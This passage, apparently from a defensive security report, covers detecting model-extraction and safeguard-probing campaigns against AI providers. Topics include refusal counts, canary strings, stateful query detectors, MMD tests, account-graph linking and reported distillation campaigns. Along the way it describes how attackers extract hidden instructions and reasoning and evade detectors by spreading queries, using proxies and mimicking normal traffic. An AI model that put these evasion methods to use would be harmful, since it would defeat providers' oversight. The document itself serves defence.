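A person who probes a model's behaviour may have a valid account. They may want the hidden instructions that an application gives the model, or its reasoning traces, which are the text it writes while working towards an answer. Providers often hide or summarise these traces because they are valuable for training other models. The person may also want to learn which topics and phrasings the system's safeguards block.

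Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes one such effort, in which an unnamed laboratory sent more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the laboratory then used those techniques in a larger distillation attack.

The test left two patterns that an operator could look for. The early requests varied a lot and mostly failed. The later requests were far more numerous and resembled the few that had succeeded. An analyst who finds the test can search later traffic, including traffic from other accounts, for prompts similar to the successful ones. This works only if the operator has kept the prompts or their embeddings long enough.

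Refusals are the simplest measure of the early phase. Suppose an account makes 200 requests a day and the system normally refuses 1 per cent, or two a day. If refusals were independent, the chance of ten or more in a day would be about 1 in 21,500. An operator with 100,000 such accounts would therefore see about five of them reach ten refusals by chance every day. The real number would be higher because refusals come in clusters. A user who gets one refusal often rewords the question and tries again.

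The variety of an account's refusals helps distinguish someone probing the safeguards from an ordinary user. A crime novelist may get ten refusals in an afternoon, all for violence, while someone probing the safeguards is more likely to get refusals for violence, malware, drugs and hidden instructions within the same hour. If the filter records the category of each refusal, the operator can count how many categories an account has triggered.

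Both measures miss an attempt that fails without a refusal. A model asked for its hidden reasoning might ignore that part of the request and answer the rest, and the log would show an ordinary completed answer. To catch such attempts, the operator needs a classifier that detects them from the prompt. A simpler check for leaks of hidden instructions is to place a random string in the instructions and raise an alert if it appears in an answer. False alarms are very rare, but this check misses answers that paraphrase the instructions.

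Spreading the requests over many accounts also weakens the signal. Suppose somebody divides 12,000 tests among 300 accounts, so that each sends 40 tests alongside 1,960 ordinary requests. If the system refuses 36 of the 40 tests and about 20 of the ordinary requests, each account's refusal rate rises from 1 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and a rule that triggers only on a fivefold rise would miss it.

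### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Researchers have also tried to detect probing by its repetition. The early work was on image classifiers. An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier but wants it to mislabel a picture can send it thousands of slightly altered copies and watch how the answers change. The series of queries looks suspicious even though each copy looks harmless.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a detector that keeps a history of queries, which is what "stateful" means. For each new query x it computes an embedding e(x), finds the k most similar earlier queries x₁ to x_k from the same account, and averages the distances:

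d(x) = (1/k) × (‖e(x) − e(x₁)‖ + … + ‖e(x) − e(x_k)‖)

The detector flags the account if d(x) falls below a threshold. An ordinary user's holiday photographs are usually far apart, while altered copies of one photograph lie close together.

Tracking each account's history separately has a weakness, because a new account starts with no history. *Blacklight* (2022), by Huiying Li, Shawn Shan and colleagues, describes a detector that still works after the attacker's account has been closed. It hashes many overlapping pieces of each image, keeps a small set of the hashes as a fingerprint, and looks for earlier images that share many of them. In the published tests, Blacklight detected all eight attacks, often after a few queries.

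Those results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the detectors. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Ryan Feng, Ashish Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and similar detectors against attackers who used a detector's rejections to learn which queries it treated as similar. On several datasets, adapting in this way raised the attackers' success rate from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already warned in 2019 that attackers could disguise related queries.

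A cluster of near-duplicates is therefore reasonable evidence of probing, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no capable attacker is probing. Feng and colleagues' result also supports sometimes flagging a query silently, because each visible rejection gives the attacker information. However, the operator then lets some harmful queries through while it watches.

These detection rates are for images and do not carry over to language models. The closest match in text is best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many slight variations of one prompt. The method needs some adjustment for text because chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with every turn, making each request nearly identical to the one before it. Comparing only the newest user message avoids that problem, and removing an application's fixed template avoids a similar one.

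Near-duplicate matching would probably work less well on the twelve thousand requests that Anthropic describes, because each used a different technique. But someone comparing techniques might well keep the underlying question the same, so comparing parts of prompts could find a link that comparing whole prompts would miss. A history for each account would still fail against requests spread thinly over many accounts, a weakness that *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* found in per-account monitors for language models.

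### A rule that joins three records

A rule can combine an identity event, an audit event and a rise in refusals. In the rule below, the "owner" is a person's account or, for a short-lived service account, the project that created it. The numbers are starting points for an operator to adjust to its own traffic.

```
every 5 minutes, for each owner:

    IDENTITY = in the past 24 hours, the owner signed in, created a key
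               or called a model from a network operator
               not seen for this owner in the past 90 days

    AUDIT    = within 2 hours after IDENTITY, the owner
                 listed models or checked their availability, or
                 read the logging settings, or
                 sent invalid requests to 3 or more models or regions, or
                 enabled or called a model for the first time

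    REFUSALS = since IDENTITY, the owner has
                 at least 20 requests, and
                 at least 5 refusals, and
                 a refusal rate 5 or more times the 30-day average

    if IDENTITY and AUDIT and REFUSALS:
        raise an urgent alert
    else if IDENTITY and AUDIT:
        raise an ordinary alert

    if the owner deleted the logging settings outside planned work:
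        raise an urgent alert, whatever else is true
```

The minimum counts prevent an alert when, say, one of an owner's first two requests is refused. The ordinary alert is meant to catch thieves who never ask for anything prohibited, like the three users in Microsoft's complaint. It also comes sooner, which matters when an intruder can make 500,000 calls in a working day.

In the earlier case, d.reyes's account signed in from a new device at 09:02 and created key K7. Suppose the network is also new, and at 09:20 someone uses K7 to list the available models and send one invalid request to each of four. The rule raises an ordinary alert by 09:25. By 10:00, 18 of K7's 60 requests have been refused, a rate of 30 per cent against a usual 1 per cent, and the alert becomes urgent. A reviewer still can't be sure that a thief is involved, but has good reason to phone the engineer.

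Requiring several signals greatly reduces the number of alerts. Suppose that on a given day, 2 per cent of 10,000 owners appear on a new network, 3 per cent trigger the audit condition and 0.5 per cent have a jump in refusals. If these events were unrelated, about six owners a day would meet the first two conditions, and one owner would meet all three about every 33 days. In practice they are related, since an engineer who has just moved to a new server is more likely than usual to list models and send faulty requests, so alerts would be more frequent than this.

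### Developers, automated tests and security researchers

Most activity that meets the audit condition comes from developers. Someone debugging a program tends to repeat the same error on the same model, then send a corrected request that works. A thief testing a key is more likely to send one invalid request to each of several models without correcting any of them. A reviewer can therefore learn more from the sequence of errors than from their number, and more still from a matching code change or deployment record.

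Automated tests can produce alarming refusal rates because some of them check that the safeguards work. They usually run on a schedule, from the same service account, with the same prompts. If the prompt hashes match those from the previous run, the refusals probably come from the test suite. Giving each suite its own key keeps its refusals out of other users' averages.

Security researchers are the hardest group to distinguish from attackers because they do much the same things. A company that hires testers can register their keys, networks and dates in advance and lower the priority of alerts that match all three. Exempting the key alone would be risky, since anyone who stole it would also be exempt. Independent researchers often give no notice, so a reviewer may have to contact them or wait for their report.

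People's claims about themselves are weak evidence. The hacking tool that Clark describes used prompts that presented its activity as authorised testing. Even a real reward for reporting a flaw does not rule someone out as an attacker. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected such rewards from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Confirmation from the key's owner, through a contact that was on file before the alert, is much more reliable.

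## Detecting extraction in the queries of one account or one stretch of traffic

Extraction takes far more calls than testing a stolen key. In the earlier example, the firm copying a contract reviewer used 50,000. An operator can look for a pattern in those calls, either in one account's history or in a traffic window, a batch of recent requests that may come from many accounts. The methods range from simple counts to statistical tests that compare the batch with harmless traffic.

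### Volume, subject, templates and reasoning

Volume is the easiest signal to measure, and output tokens measure it better than requests do because the attacker trains the copy on the model's answers. An attacker who spreads 50,000 requests over 30 days sends only about 1,700 a day, which a busy customer-service application could easily exceed. Comparing an account with its own past and with similar customers therefore works better than a fixed limit.

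An attacker who is copying one skill also tends to stay on one subject. The operator can measure this by averaging the similarity between the embeddings of an account's prompts. To find templates, a program can remove names, numbers and pasted documents from each prompt and hash the rest, so prompts with the same template give the same hash. Embeddings can catch reworded templates. A classifier can estimate what share of prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, as the example prompt in Anthropic's February announcement did.

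Harmless accounts can show all of these signals. Suppose one account belongs to the firm copying the contract reviewer and another to a law firm that uses the same model to check its clients' contracts.

| Over 30 days | Copying firm | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Prompts about contracts | 98% | 97% |
| Prompts that share the commonest template | 95% | 99% |
| Prompts that ask for written-out reasoning | 90% | 15% |

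The law firm sends more requests, and they are just as narrow and repetitive. Only the requests for reasoning distinguish the two, and that difference would disappear if the law firm asked its tool to explain its advice. These signals can help an operator decide which accounts to examine first, but they are too weak to justify closing an account.

### Token probabilities

Some request settings provide more specific evidence of extraction. A language model computes a score for every token it could write next. Some providers have let callers see the probabilities of the top few tokens, or use a setting called logit bias to raise and lower the scores of chosen tokens. Applications use these settings, for example, to measure a model's confidence or to restrict its answers to "yes" and "no". Applications seldom need to repeat one prompt thousands of times with different biases, so an operator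 that logs the settings can search for such repetition.

The pattern matters because of an attack that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues carried out with OpenAI's permission and described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model may score 100,000 tokens, but it calculates all those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. With enough sets of scores, an attacker can work out the length of that list and recover the model's final layer, up to a mathematical transformation. Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defences include refusing requests that combine logit bias with token probabilities, since access to both makes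 the attack about ten times cheaper.

Most extraction needs only the text of the answers, so an account that never touches these settings could still be copying the model.

### PRADA and the spacing of queries

Researchers have tried to replace separate signals with a single test of whether a set of queries looks natural. PRADA, a detector from 2018, was designed for image classifiers and works on one account at a time:

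1. The account sends an image, and the classifier assigns it to a class, such as "stop sign".
2. PRADA measures the distance from this image to its nearest earlier neighbour, meaning the most similar image that the account has already sent in the same class. To save work, it compares the new image only with a selection of earlier ones that are reasonably far apart.
3. It adds the distance to a list for the account.
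4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average. It then tests how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. If the fit is too poor, it flags the account.

The test in step 4 is the Shapiro-Wilk test. For n distances, it calculates

W = (a₁d₍₁₎ + … + aₙd₍ₙ₎)² / ((d₁ − d̄)² + … + (dₙ − d̄)²)

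where d₍₁₎ is the smallest distance and d₍ₙ₎ the largest, d̄ is their average, and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights that reflect how a normal sample of that size would spread out. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. The operator chooses the threshold by running the test on harmless queries.

PRADA assumes that the distances between an ordinary user's images vary naturally and roughly follow a bell curve, and that an attacker controls the spacing. Many early attacks started from a few real images and altered each by a set amount, so the distances clustered around a few values and W fell. In the original tests, PRADA detected the previously known attacks with no false positives. It missed a new attack on a road-sign classifier until it was given a stricter threshold, which caused some false positives.

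The first assumption could fail even with images. A self-driving car sends a series of photographs of the same sign as it approaches, then moves on to another sign. Distances are short within each series and long between series, so they don't form a bell curve. The stricter threshold produced many false positives on harmless photographs of this kind. Chat has the same structure, because people ask several follow-up questions about one topic before changing the subject. Applications that put every question into one template also produce unnaturally short distances. A language model also has no fixed classes like "stop sign", so it is unclear which earlier queries PRADA should compare with a new one.

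The second assumption fails when attackers use natural data. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who used pictures of clothing to copy a classifier of handwritten digits. The attacker's W was only slightly lower than an ordinary user's. Although the pictures were unrelated to digits, they all came from one natural collection, so the distances between them looked natural.

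Extraction proved even harder to detect in text queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, ran PRADA on streams of text queries, using embeddings to measure distance. It flagged 51.6 per cent of harmless streams and 49.0 per cent of attacks, which is no better than chance.

### Comparing an account with the training data

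Later detectors compare an account's queries with the data the operator expects, so clothing pictures sent to a digit classifier would stand out even if the distances between them looked natural. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which keeps each user's latest 100 images. A neural network reduces each image to 32 numbers, and VarDetect measures how far the batch lies from the classifier's training images. The network learns from the training images and noisy versions of them, so the operator needs no examples of real attacks.

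The right threshold depends on which users the operator wants to admit. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged all three main types of attack on three image datasets and let through two kinds of harmless users. At 0.25, it also flagged harmless users on two of the datasets because they sent related images from classes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar road signs.

Pal and colleagues also simulated attackers who mixed their queries with harmless ones. On a dataset of clothing images, VarDetect caught attackers at the 0.25 threshold when attack queries made up 15 per cent of the total, but missed them at 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, however, the attacker must send about 20 queries for every useful one.

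Account-aware distribution discrepancy, the method in Mei and colleagues' paper, also keeps a window of recent queries for each account. It groups the queries by the class the model assigned and compares the average and spread of each group with those of the training images in that class. The account's score is the weighted sum of the differences. The method assumes only that harmless queries resemble the training data more closely than attack queries do overall, so some harmless queries can look stranger than some attack queries. It still needs classes, which language models don't have, and the training data, which an operator that rents its model from another company won't have.

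### Maximum mean discrepancy

The detector that Liu and colleagues propose needs neither classes nor training data. It compares the embeddings of recent prompts with those of past harmless prompts, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect had already applied to images:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

- x and x′ are the embeddings of two different prompts from harmless reference traffic.
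- y and y′ are the embeddings of two different prompts from the window under test.
- k is a kernel, a function that measures similarity. It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
- E means the average over all such pairs.

The first term measures how similar harmless prompts are to one another, the second does the same for prompts in the window, and the third measures how similar the two groups are to each other. If both groups come from the same mix of prompts, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

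The kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between two embeddings and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues set σ to four different multiples of the median distance between harmless prompts and average the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend too much on any one value of σ.

As a toy example, suppose half the prompts a service normally receives are about contracts and half are about programming. Let k be 1 for two prompts on the same subject and 0.2 for two on different subjects. In the window under test, 90 per cent of the prompts are about contracts and the other 10 per cent are about programming.

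- Two reference prompts share a subject half the time, so E k(x, x′) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.
- Two window prompts share a subject with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so E k(y, y′) = 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.856.
- One prompt from each group share a subject half the time, so E k(x, y) = 0.6.

MMD² is therefore 0.6 + 0.856 − 1.2 = 0.256. A window with the usual even split would give 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.

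Now suppose these suspicious prompts make up a tenth of a window of otherwise typical traffic. The share about contracts is then 54 per cent, and MMD² drops to 0.00256, a hundredth of its former value. In general, if a fraction ρ of the window comes from the attacker, MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic. At 5 per cent, it is a four-hundredth of that value.

Real windows also vary by chance. For harmless traffic, doubling the number of prompts in the window roughly halves this variation. An operator therefore needs a window about four times as large to detect an attacker with half the share of traffic.

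### Calibration on harmless traffic

Because of this random variation, the detector needs a threshold above zero. Liu and colleagues set it without examples of attacks. They put 80 per cent of the harmless prompts in a reference pool and kept the rest to measure false positives. They then drew 1,000 pairs of batches from the pool, calculated MMD² for each pair, and used the 95th percentile as the threshold.

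To test a new window, the detector compares it with 20 random batches from the pool and flags it if the average score is above the threshold. Averaging removes much of the chance variation. The detector flagged 5.3 per cent of harmless windows when it used a single comparison, about what a threshold at the 95th percentile would produce, but only 0.3 per cent when it used 20.

### Results on fourteen pairs

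The test used fourteen pairs from four extraction scenarios, each matching attack prompts with harmless ones. One pair compared medical questions meant to steal a model's knowledge with medical questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Another compared questions inside an extraction template with the same kind of questions without it. The other twelve came from two scenarios for copying text classifiers and similar models, with attack prompts derived from Wikipedia text and harmless prompts taken from standard datasets such as film reviews and news stories.

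Each window held 1,500 prompts. For three of the detectors, the table gives the percentage of windows flagged, averaged over all fourteen pairs. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each prompt lies from the average harmless prompt, allowing for how much harmless prompts vary. The PRADA results are for a version that Liu and colleagues adapted to text windows and calibrated on harmless prompts.

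| Share of attack prompts in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 70.5 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 93.7 | 83.2 | 25.4 |
| 25% | 100.0 | 91.9 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 99.0 | 66.3 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Average of the five attack rows | 90.5 | 88.9 | 49.3 |

MMD detected all the pure attack traffic and an average of 90.5 per cent across the five attack shares. Its balanced accuracy, the average of this detection rate and the proportion of harmless windows it correctly passed, was (90.5 + 99.7) / 2 = 95.1 per cent. Both averages depend on the choice of attack shares, three of which are 25 per cent or more. An operator that anticipates an attack share of around 5 per cent can expect a detection rate closer to 59 per cent.

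The low false-positive rate is MMD's main advantage. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 windows a day, and in ten of them 10 per cent of the prompts are attacks. MMD would flag about nine of the ten, along with 30 harmless windows, for a precision of about 24 per cent. Mahalanobis distance would flag about eight, and more than 1,400 harmless windows. After a correct MMD alert, a reviewer would still have to find about 150 attack prompts among the window's 1,500.

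Detection rates also varied widely between pairs. At a 5 per cent share, MMD detected every window with the extraction template but only 4 per cent of windows in the two hardest pairs, which mixed Wikipedia-based attack prompts with ordinary reading-comprehension questions. For the medical pair, the closest to real chatbot traffic, it detected 47 per cent of windows at a 5 per cent share and all of them at 10 per cent.

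Window size matters most when attack prompts are a small share of the traffic. On five of the pairs, when that share was 5 per cent, the detection rate was 74.4 per cent with windows of 1,500 prompts but only 1.2 per cent with windows of 100. Pure attack traffic remained easy to detect in the smaller windows. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised the detection rate at the 5 per cent share to 83.6 per cent, while false positives rose from zero to 1.6 per cent.

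### Do extraction queries look unusual?

These detectors all assume that extraction queries differ from harmless ones. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises most defences for expecting attackers to send out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the model's training data. Modern models learn from vast and varied public data, and attackers may have similarly broad data that suits the task. An attacker with a limited budget also has reason to choose relevant queries. The paper therefore proposes replacing the deployed model with a group of models that are harder to copy, so that the defender doesn't need to identify the attacker.

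Mei and colleagues argue the opposite, that attackers must be short of data like the target's training data, because anyone with plenty of it could train a comparable model without stealing anything. This is a reasonable argument for image classifiers, where the training data is often the owner's most valuable asset. It is much weaker for language models, because realistic questions are easy to find and the answers are the expensive part. A relay, which forwards its own users' requests to another company's model, can even collect answers to questions that ordinary people wrote.

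For individual prompts, the evidence supports the objection. Liu and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a random extraction prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 50 per cent is chance. DATE, a detector of unusual text, reached 49.5 per cent, and Mahalanobis distance reached 70.1 per cent.

MMD relies on a weaker assumption, that the overall mix of prompts differs from that of harmless traffic. This held in all fourteen pairs when the traffic consisted only of attack prompts. An attacker can try to match the harmless mix, but this may make the copy less accurate. In an experiment on film reviews, Liu and colleagues chose attack prompts that looked more like harmless traffic. When attack prompts made up 5 per cent of the traffic, detection fell from 84 to 70 per cent, while the copy's accuracy fell from 76 to 67 per cent. This trade-off may not apply to copying a general-purpose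 chatbot, because ordinary questions may be what the attacker needs.

### Gaps in the published tests

The most serious gap is that Liu and colleagues simulated a harmless user by drawing 1,500 random prompts from a pool, whereas real customers are not random samples of a service's traffic. In the toy example, a law firm and an attacker who each send 90 per cent contract questions get the same score, 0.256. The false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how often MMD would flag honest specialists. Comparing each account with its own history or with similar customers should help, although an account that has been extracting since its first day will look consistent with its own history. MMD has also performed less well on weekly populations of real users.

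Calibration depends on clean, current reference traffic. When attack prompts made up 1 per cent of Liu and colleagues' reference pool, detection at a 5 per cent share roughly halved, to 31 per cent. When they made up 5 per cent of the pool, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of harmless windows, because clean traffic no longer matched the reference. An operator that calibrates on last month's logs could run into this problem if a campaign was already under way. Harmless traffic also changes, for instance when a product launches or exam season begins, so the reference needs regular updates from accounts the operator has good reason to trust.

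None of these tests used records of a real campaign against a deployed language model. PRADA, VarDetect and account-aware discrepancy were tested by their designers on image classifiers. The MMD test used only the text of prompts, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding times and account details. They acknowledge that the test did not cover long conversations, tool use, the traffic patterns of a live service or every language.

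Pooling traffic from many accounts does not remove the need for those details. On a service with 100 million queries a day, the earlier example of 30,000 prompts from 300 accounts over two weeks would be about 0.002 per cent of the traffic, far too little for MMD to detect. Those prompts might make up close to 100 per cent of a window containing only the 300 accounts, but the operator would first need some reason to group them.

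## Linking accounts through identity, payment and network records

Payment, device, network and registration records can give an operator a reason to group accounts before anyone compares their prompts. The usual tool is an account graph. Each node is an account, and a link joins two accounts that share a detail such as a bank card, device, network address, registration pattern or fixed prompt. A link has more weight when the shared detail more strongly suggests that the same party controls both accounts. Accounts joined by heavy links form a cluster, which a reviewer can examine as a whole.

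Operators can buy part of this account linking as a service. *Multi-account and account sharing abuse evaluation (v2)*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, describes a tool that takes device details and a registration or sign-in event and returns a risk signal for people who open several accounts. An AI provider would still have to add its own records, such as prompt templates and API key use.

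### Weighting links by rarity

Like a busy network address, any detail that many accounts share is weak evidence of a common operator. A simple way to allow for this is to weight each shared value by its rarity:

weight = log₁₀(N / n)

Suppose a service has N accounts and n of them have a particular value. The probability that an unrelated account has that value is about n/N. If one operator's accounts nearly always share the value, finding it on two accounts multiplies the odds that they have the same operator by N/n. Using the logarithm of N/n as the weight lets the analyst add the weights of several shared values instead of multiplying.

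Suppose a service has a million accounts, and each account shares its operator with one other account on average. The odds that two random accounts have the same operator are then about one in a million. A total weight of 6 makes the odds even, and a total of 8 makes them about 100 to 1 in favor. The example below uses 8 as the threshold for joining two accounts.

| Shared value | Accounts that have it | Weight | Found on |
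|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card | 4 | 5.4 | A, B |
| Device identifier | 10 | 5.0 | B, C |
| Registration pattern (same email format, same hour) | 100 | 4.0 | A, B, C |
| Fixed prompt | 1,000 | 3.0 | A, B, C, D |
| Campus address | 20,000 | 1.7 | D, E, F |
| Card issuer | 100,000 | 1.0 | C, D, E, F |

Adding the weights for each pair gives these totals:

| Pair | What they share | Total |
|---|---|---|
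| A–B | Card, registration pattern, prompt | 12.4 |
| B–C | Device, registration pattern, prompt | 12.0 |
| A–C | Registration pattern, prompt | 7.0 |
| C–D | Prompt, card issuer | 4.0 |
| A–D and B–D | Prompt | 3.0 |
| D–E, D–F and E–F | Campus address, card issuer | 2.7 |
| C–E and C–F | Card issuer | 1.0 |

Only the pairs A–B and B–C pass the threshold, so A, B and C form a cluster through B. Account D is worth reviewing because it uses the same prompt. It could be a fourth campaign account with its own card, or it could belong to a student who copied the prompt from a public page. If every shared value counted equally, D would connect all six accounts, and the campus address would add 19,997 others.

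The sums are valid only if the details are independent. A and B share a card, so they necessarily share its issuer, and the table doesn't count the issuer for that pair. A device and its home network are also closely related, so an analyst might count only the one with the larger weight.

A large campaign can also make its own details look common. If 3,500 of the million accounts used one fixed prompt because a single attacker controlled them all, the formula would give that prompt a weight of only 2.5. Counting n only among long-standing accounts that the operator trusts avoids this.

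A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare. A program can instead list the accounts that share each value and compare only accounts on the same list. The 20,000 campus accounts alone still make 200 million pairs, so it makes sense to skip the most common values at first and add their small weights only to pairs that already share a rarer value.

### False links and missing links

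According to Anthropic's September report, proxy services create accounts with stolen credit cards, so even a strong link such as a shared card could connect a fraudulent account to that of the card's real owner. The owner's account is usually older and has different devices and addresses. A reviewer should check for these differences before suspending every account in a cluster.

Accounts from the same supplier can also look as if one operator runs them. Okta, which sells sign-in software, investigated a large number of suspicious registrations that used several disposable email domains. Similarities between the email providers' websites led its analysts to many online shops, hosted in Vietnam, that were involved in selling accounts. A shop might register 1,000 accounts in the same hour and sell them to 50 unrelated buyers. Registration details then identify the shop, while devices, payments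 and prompts from after the sale are better evidence about the buyer. Keeping these two kinds of link separate helps the analyst distinguish the shop from its buyers.

Clusters grow one link at a time, so a single wrong link can merge two large groups. In the example, if B turned out to be a stolen account, A and C would total only 7.0 and no longer pass the threshold. Requiring each new account to have heavy links to at least two members reduces such mistakes but also leaves out some real campaign accounts.

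Accounts are harder to link when they have no identifying details in common. Anthropic alleges that one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba relied on residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. A residential proxy sends traffic through home internet connections, so the accounts seem to belong to unrelated households. Virtual cards can give each account a different card number. The accounts may then share no exact value, but the combination of methods is unusual. Suppose 2 per cent of customers use disposable email, 5 per cent use virtual cards and 3 per cent connect through residential proxies. If these habits were independent, about 30 accounts in a million would have all three. Privacy-minded customers often combine them, so the real number would be higher, but 5,000 would still need an explanation.

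### Proxy networks and relays

Much of the trade in disguised access runs through proxy networks, or transfer stations. In research published in May 2026 and described in TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found services openly reselling Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Some registered accounts in bulk to collect free credits, or split one subscription among dozens of users. According to Okta's *free tokens for sale*, the Chinese-language services appear more numerous and much larger than English-language criminal ones.

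A transfer station depends on several suppliers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, lists merchants who register or acquire accounts in bulk, platforms that supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, and reverse engineers. Most of these suppliers never deal with one another directly, so a phone number or registration pattern may lead an investigator to a merchant who does not know what the accounts are for.

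One account can also carry the traffic of many people. Anthropic describes an account created with a random email address shortly before it was used. Its sign-ins came through proxies that an already banned group of accounts had also used. The account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for virus research. In another case, a Chinese app studio used proxy networks to run fake personas on dating apps, at about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. An account graph could link the studio's accounts as easily as a distiller's, so an analyst would need the prompts to tell the two apart.

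Model extraction is harder to detect when its traffic is mixed with other customers' requests. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot relayed requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that identified users of certain coding programs, then forwarded some of those users' requests to Claude. Real customers wrote these prompts, so relaying them weakens detectors that look for unnatural text and makes account and network links more important.

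Xiaomi allegedly used a variation on this method, saving conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models, then replaying them to Claude to produce training data. It apparently didn't show Claude's answers to the customers. MiniMax allegedly ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the service was meant to collect exchanges.

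SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from their own users. The provider may therefore have no SenseTime account to link to those exchanges. It can investigate the intermediaries, but its own logs are unlikely to show who later bought the transcripts.

### The reported campaigns

In its February announcement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, but Anthropic doesn't state how long the campaigns lasted, so a daily rate can't be calculated.

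Anthropic found the shared payment methods and coordinated timing mentioned earlier in DeepSeek's campaign, which was the smallest. Anthropic suspects DeepSeek was load balancing, or dividing requests among accounts to increase capacity and improve reliability. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and several routes into the service, which made the coordination harder to detect. Anthropic also used network addresses and request metadata to identify the laboratories behind the campaigns.

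The September report covers seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than nine times the February total. It attributes over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu over 17 days in June and July. Alibaba's requests contained a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Investigators can use a prompt like that to link accounts that have no card or address in common.

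For four of the campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate how much each account was doing.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
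| Moonshot, relay | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active every day. If Anthropic banned accounts during the period, the remaining ones sent more per day than the table shows. The Alibaba figure is for a peak, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Zhipu's figure may be too low because Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days, mostly for cleaning the extracted text. If the same 273 accounts sent all of them, each averaged about 1,100 a day.

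A limit of 500 requests a day per account would have stopped the average Alibaba account but none of the others in the table. A limit of 100 would also have stopped the average Zhipu account, but it would have stopped many legitimate programmers too, because a coding agent may send a new request after every step of a task. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts together sent about 30,000 requests a day, but each averaged only about six, too few for any practical limit to affect.

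Request limits can still make accounts easier to link in the account graph. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, 3 million exchanges would require 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Each extra account needs an email address, a way to pay and a network connection, and an operator who creates thousands of them is more likely to reuse one of these.

Other providers have reported campaigns in less detail. According to Lawfare, Google described one that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. At their peak, Alibaba's accounts would have sent that many in under an hour. A smaller campaign can still be worthwhile for the attacker, since Anthropic's research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its report collected. OpenAI has also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China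 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The article covers an April 2026 White House memo, which Lawfare quotes as describing campaigns that use "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

### The signals in the US advisory

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September as joint advisory AA26-251A, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (called Z.AI abroad) of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. The alleged targets include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The advisory is the US government's most detailed account of the alleged conduct.

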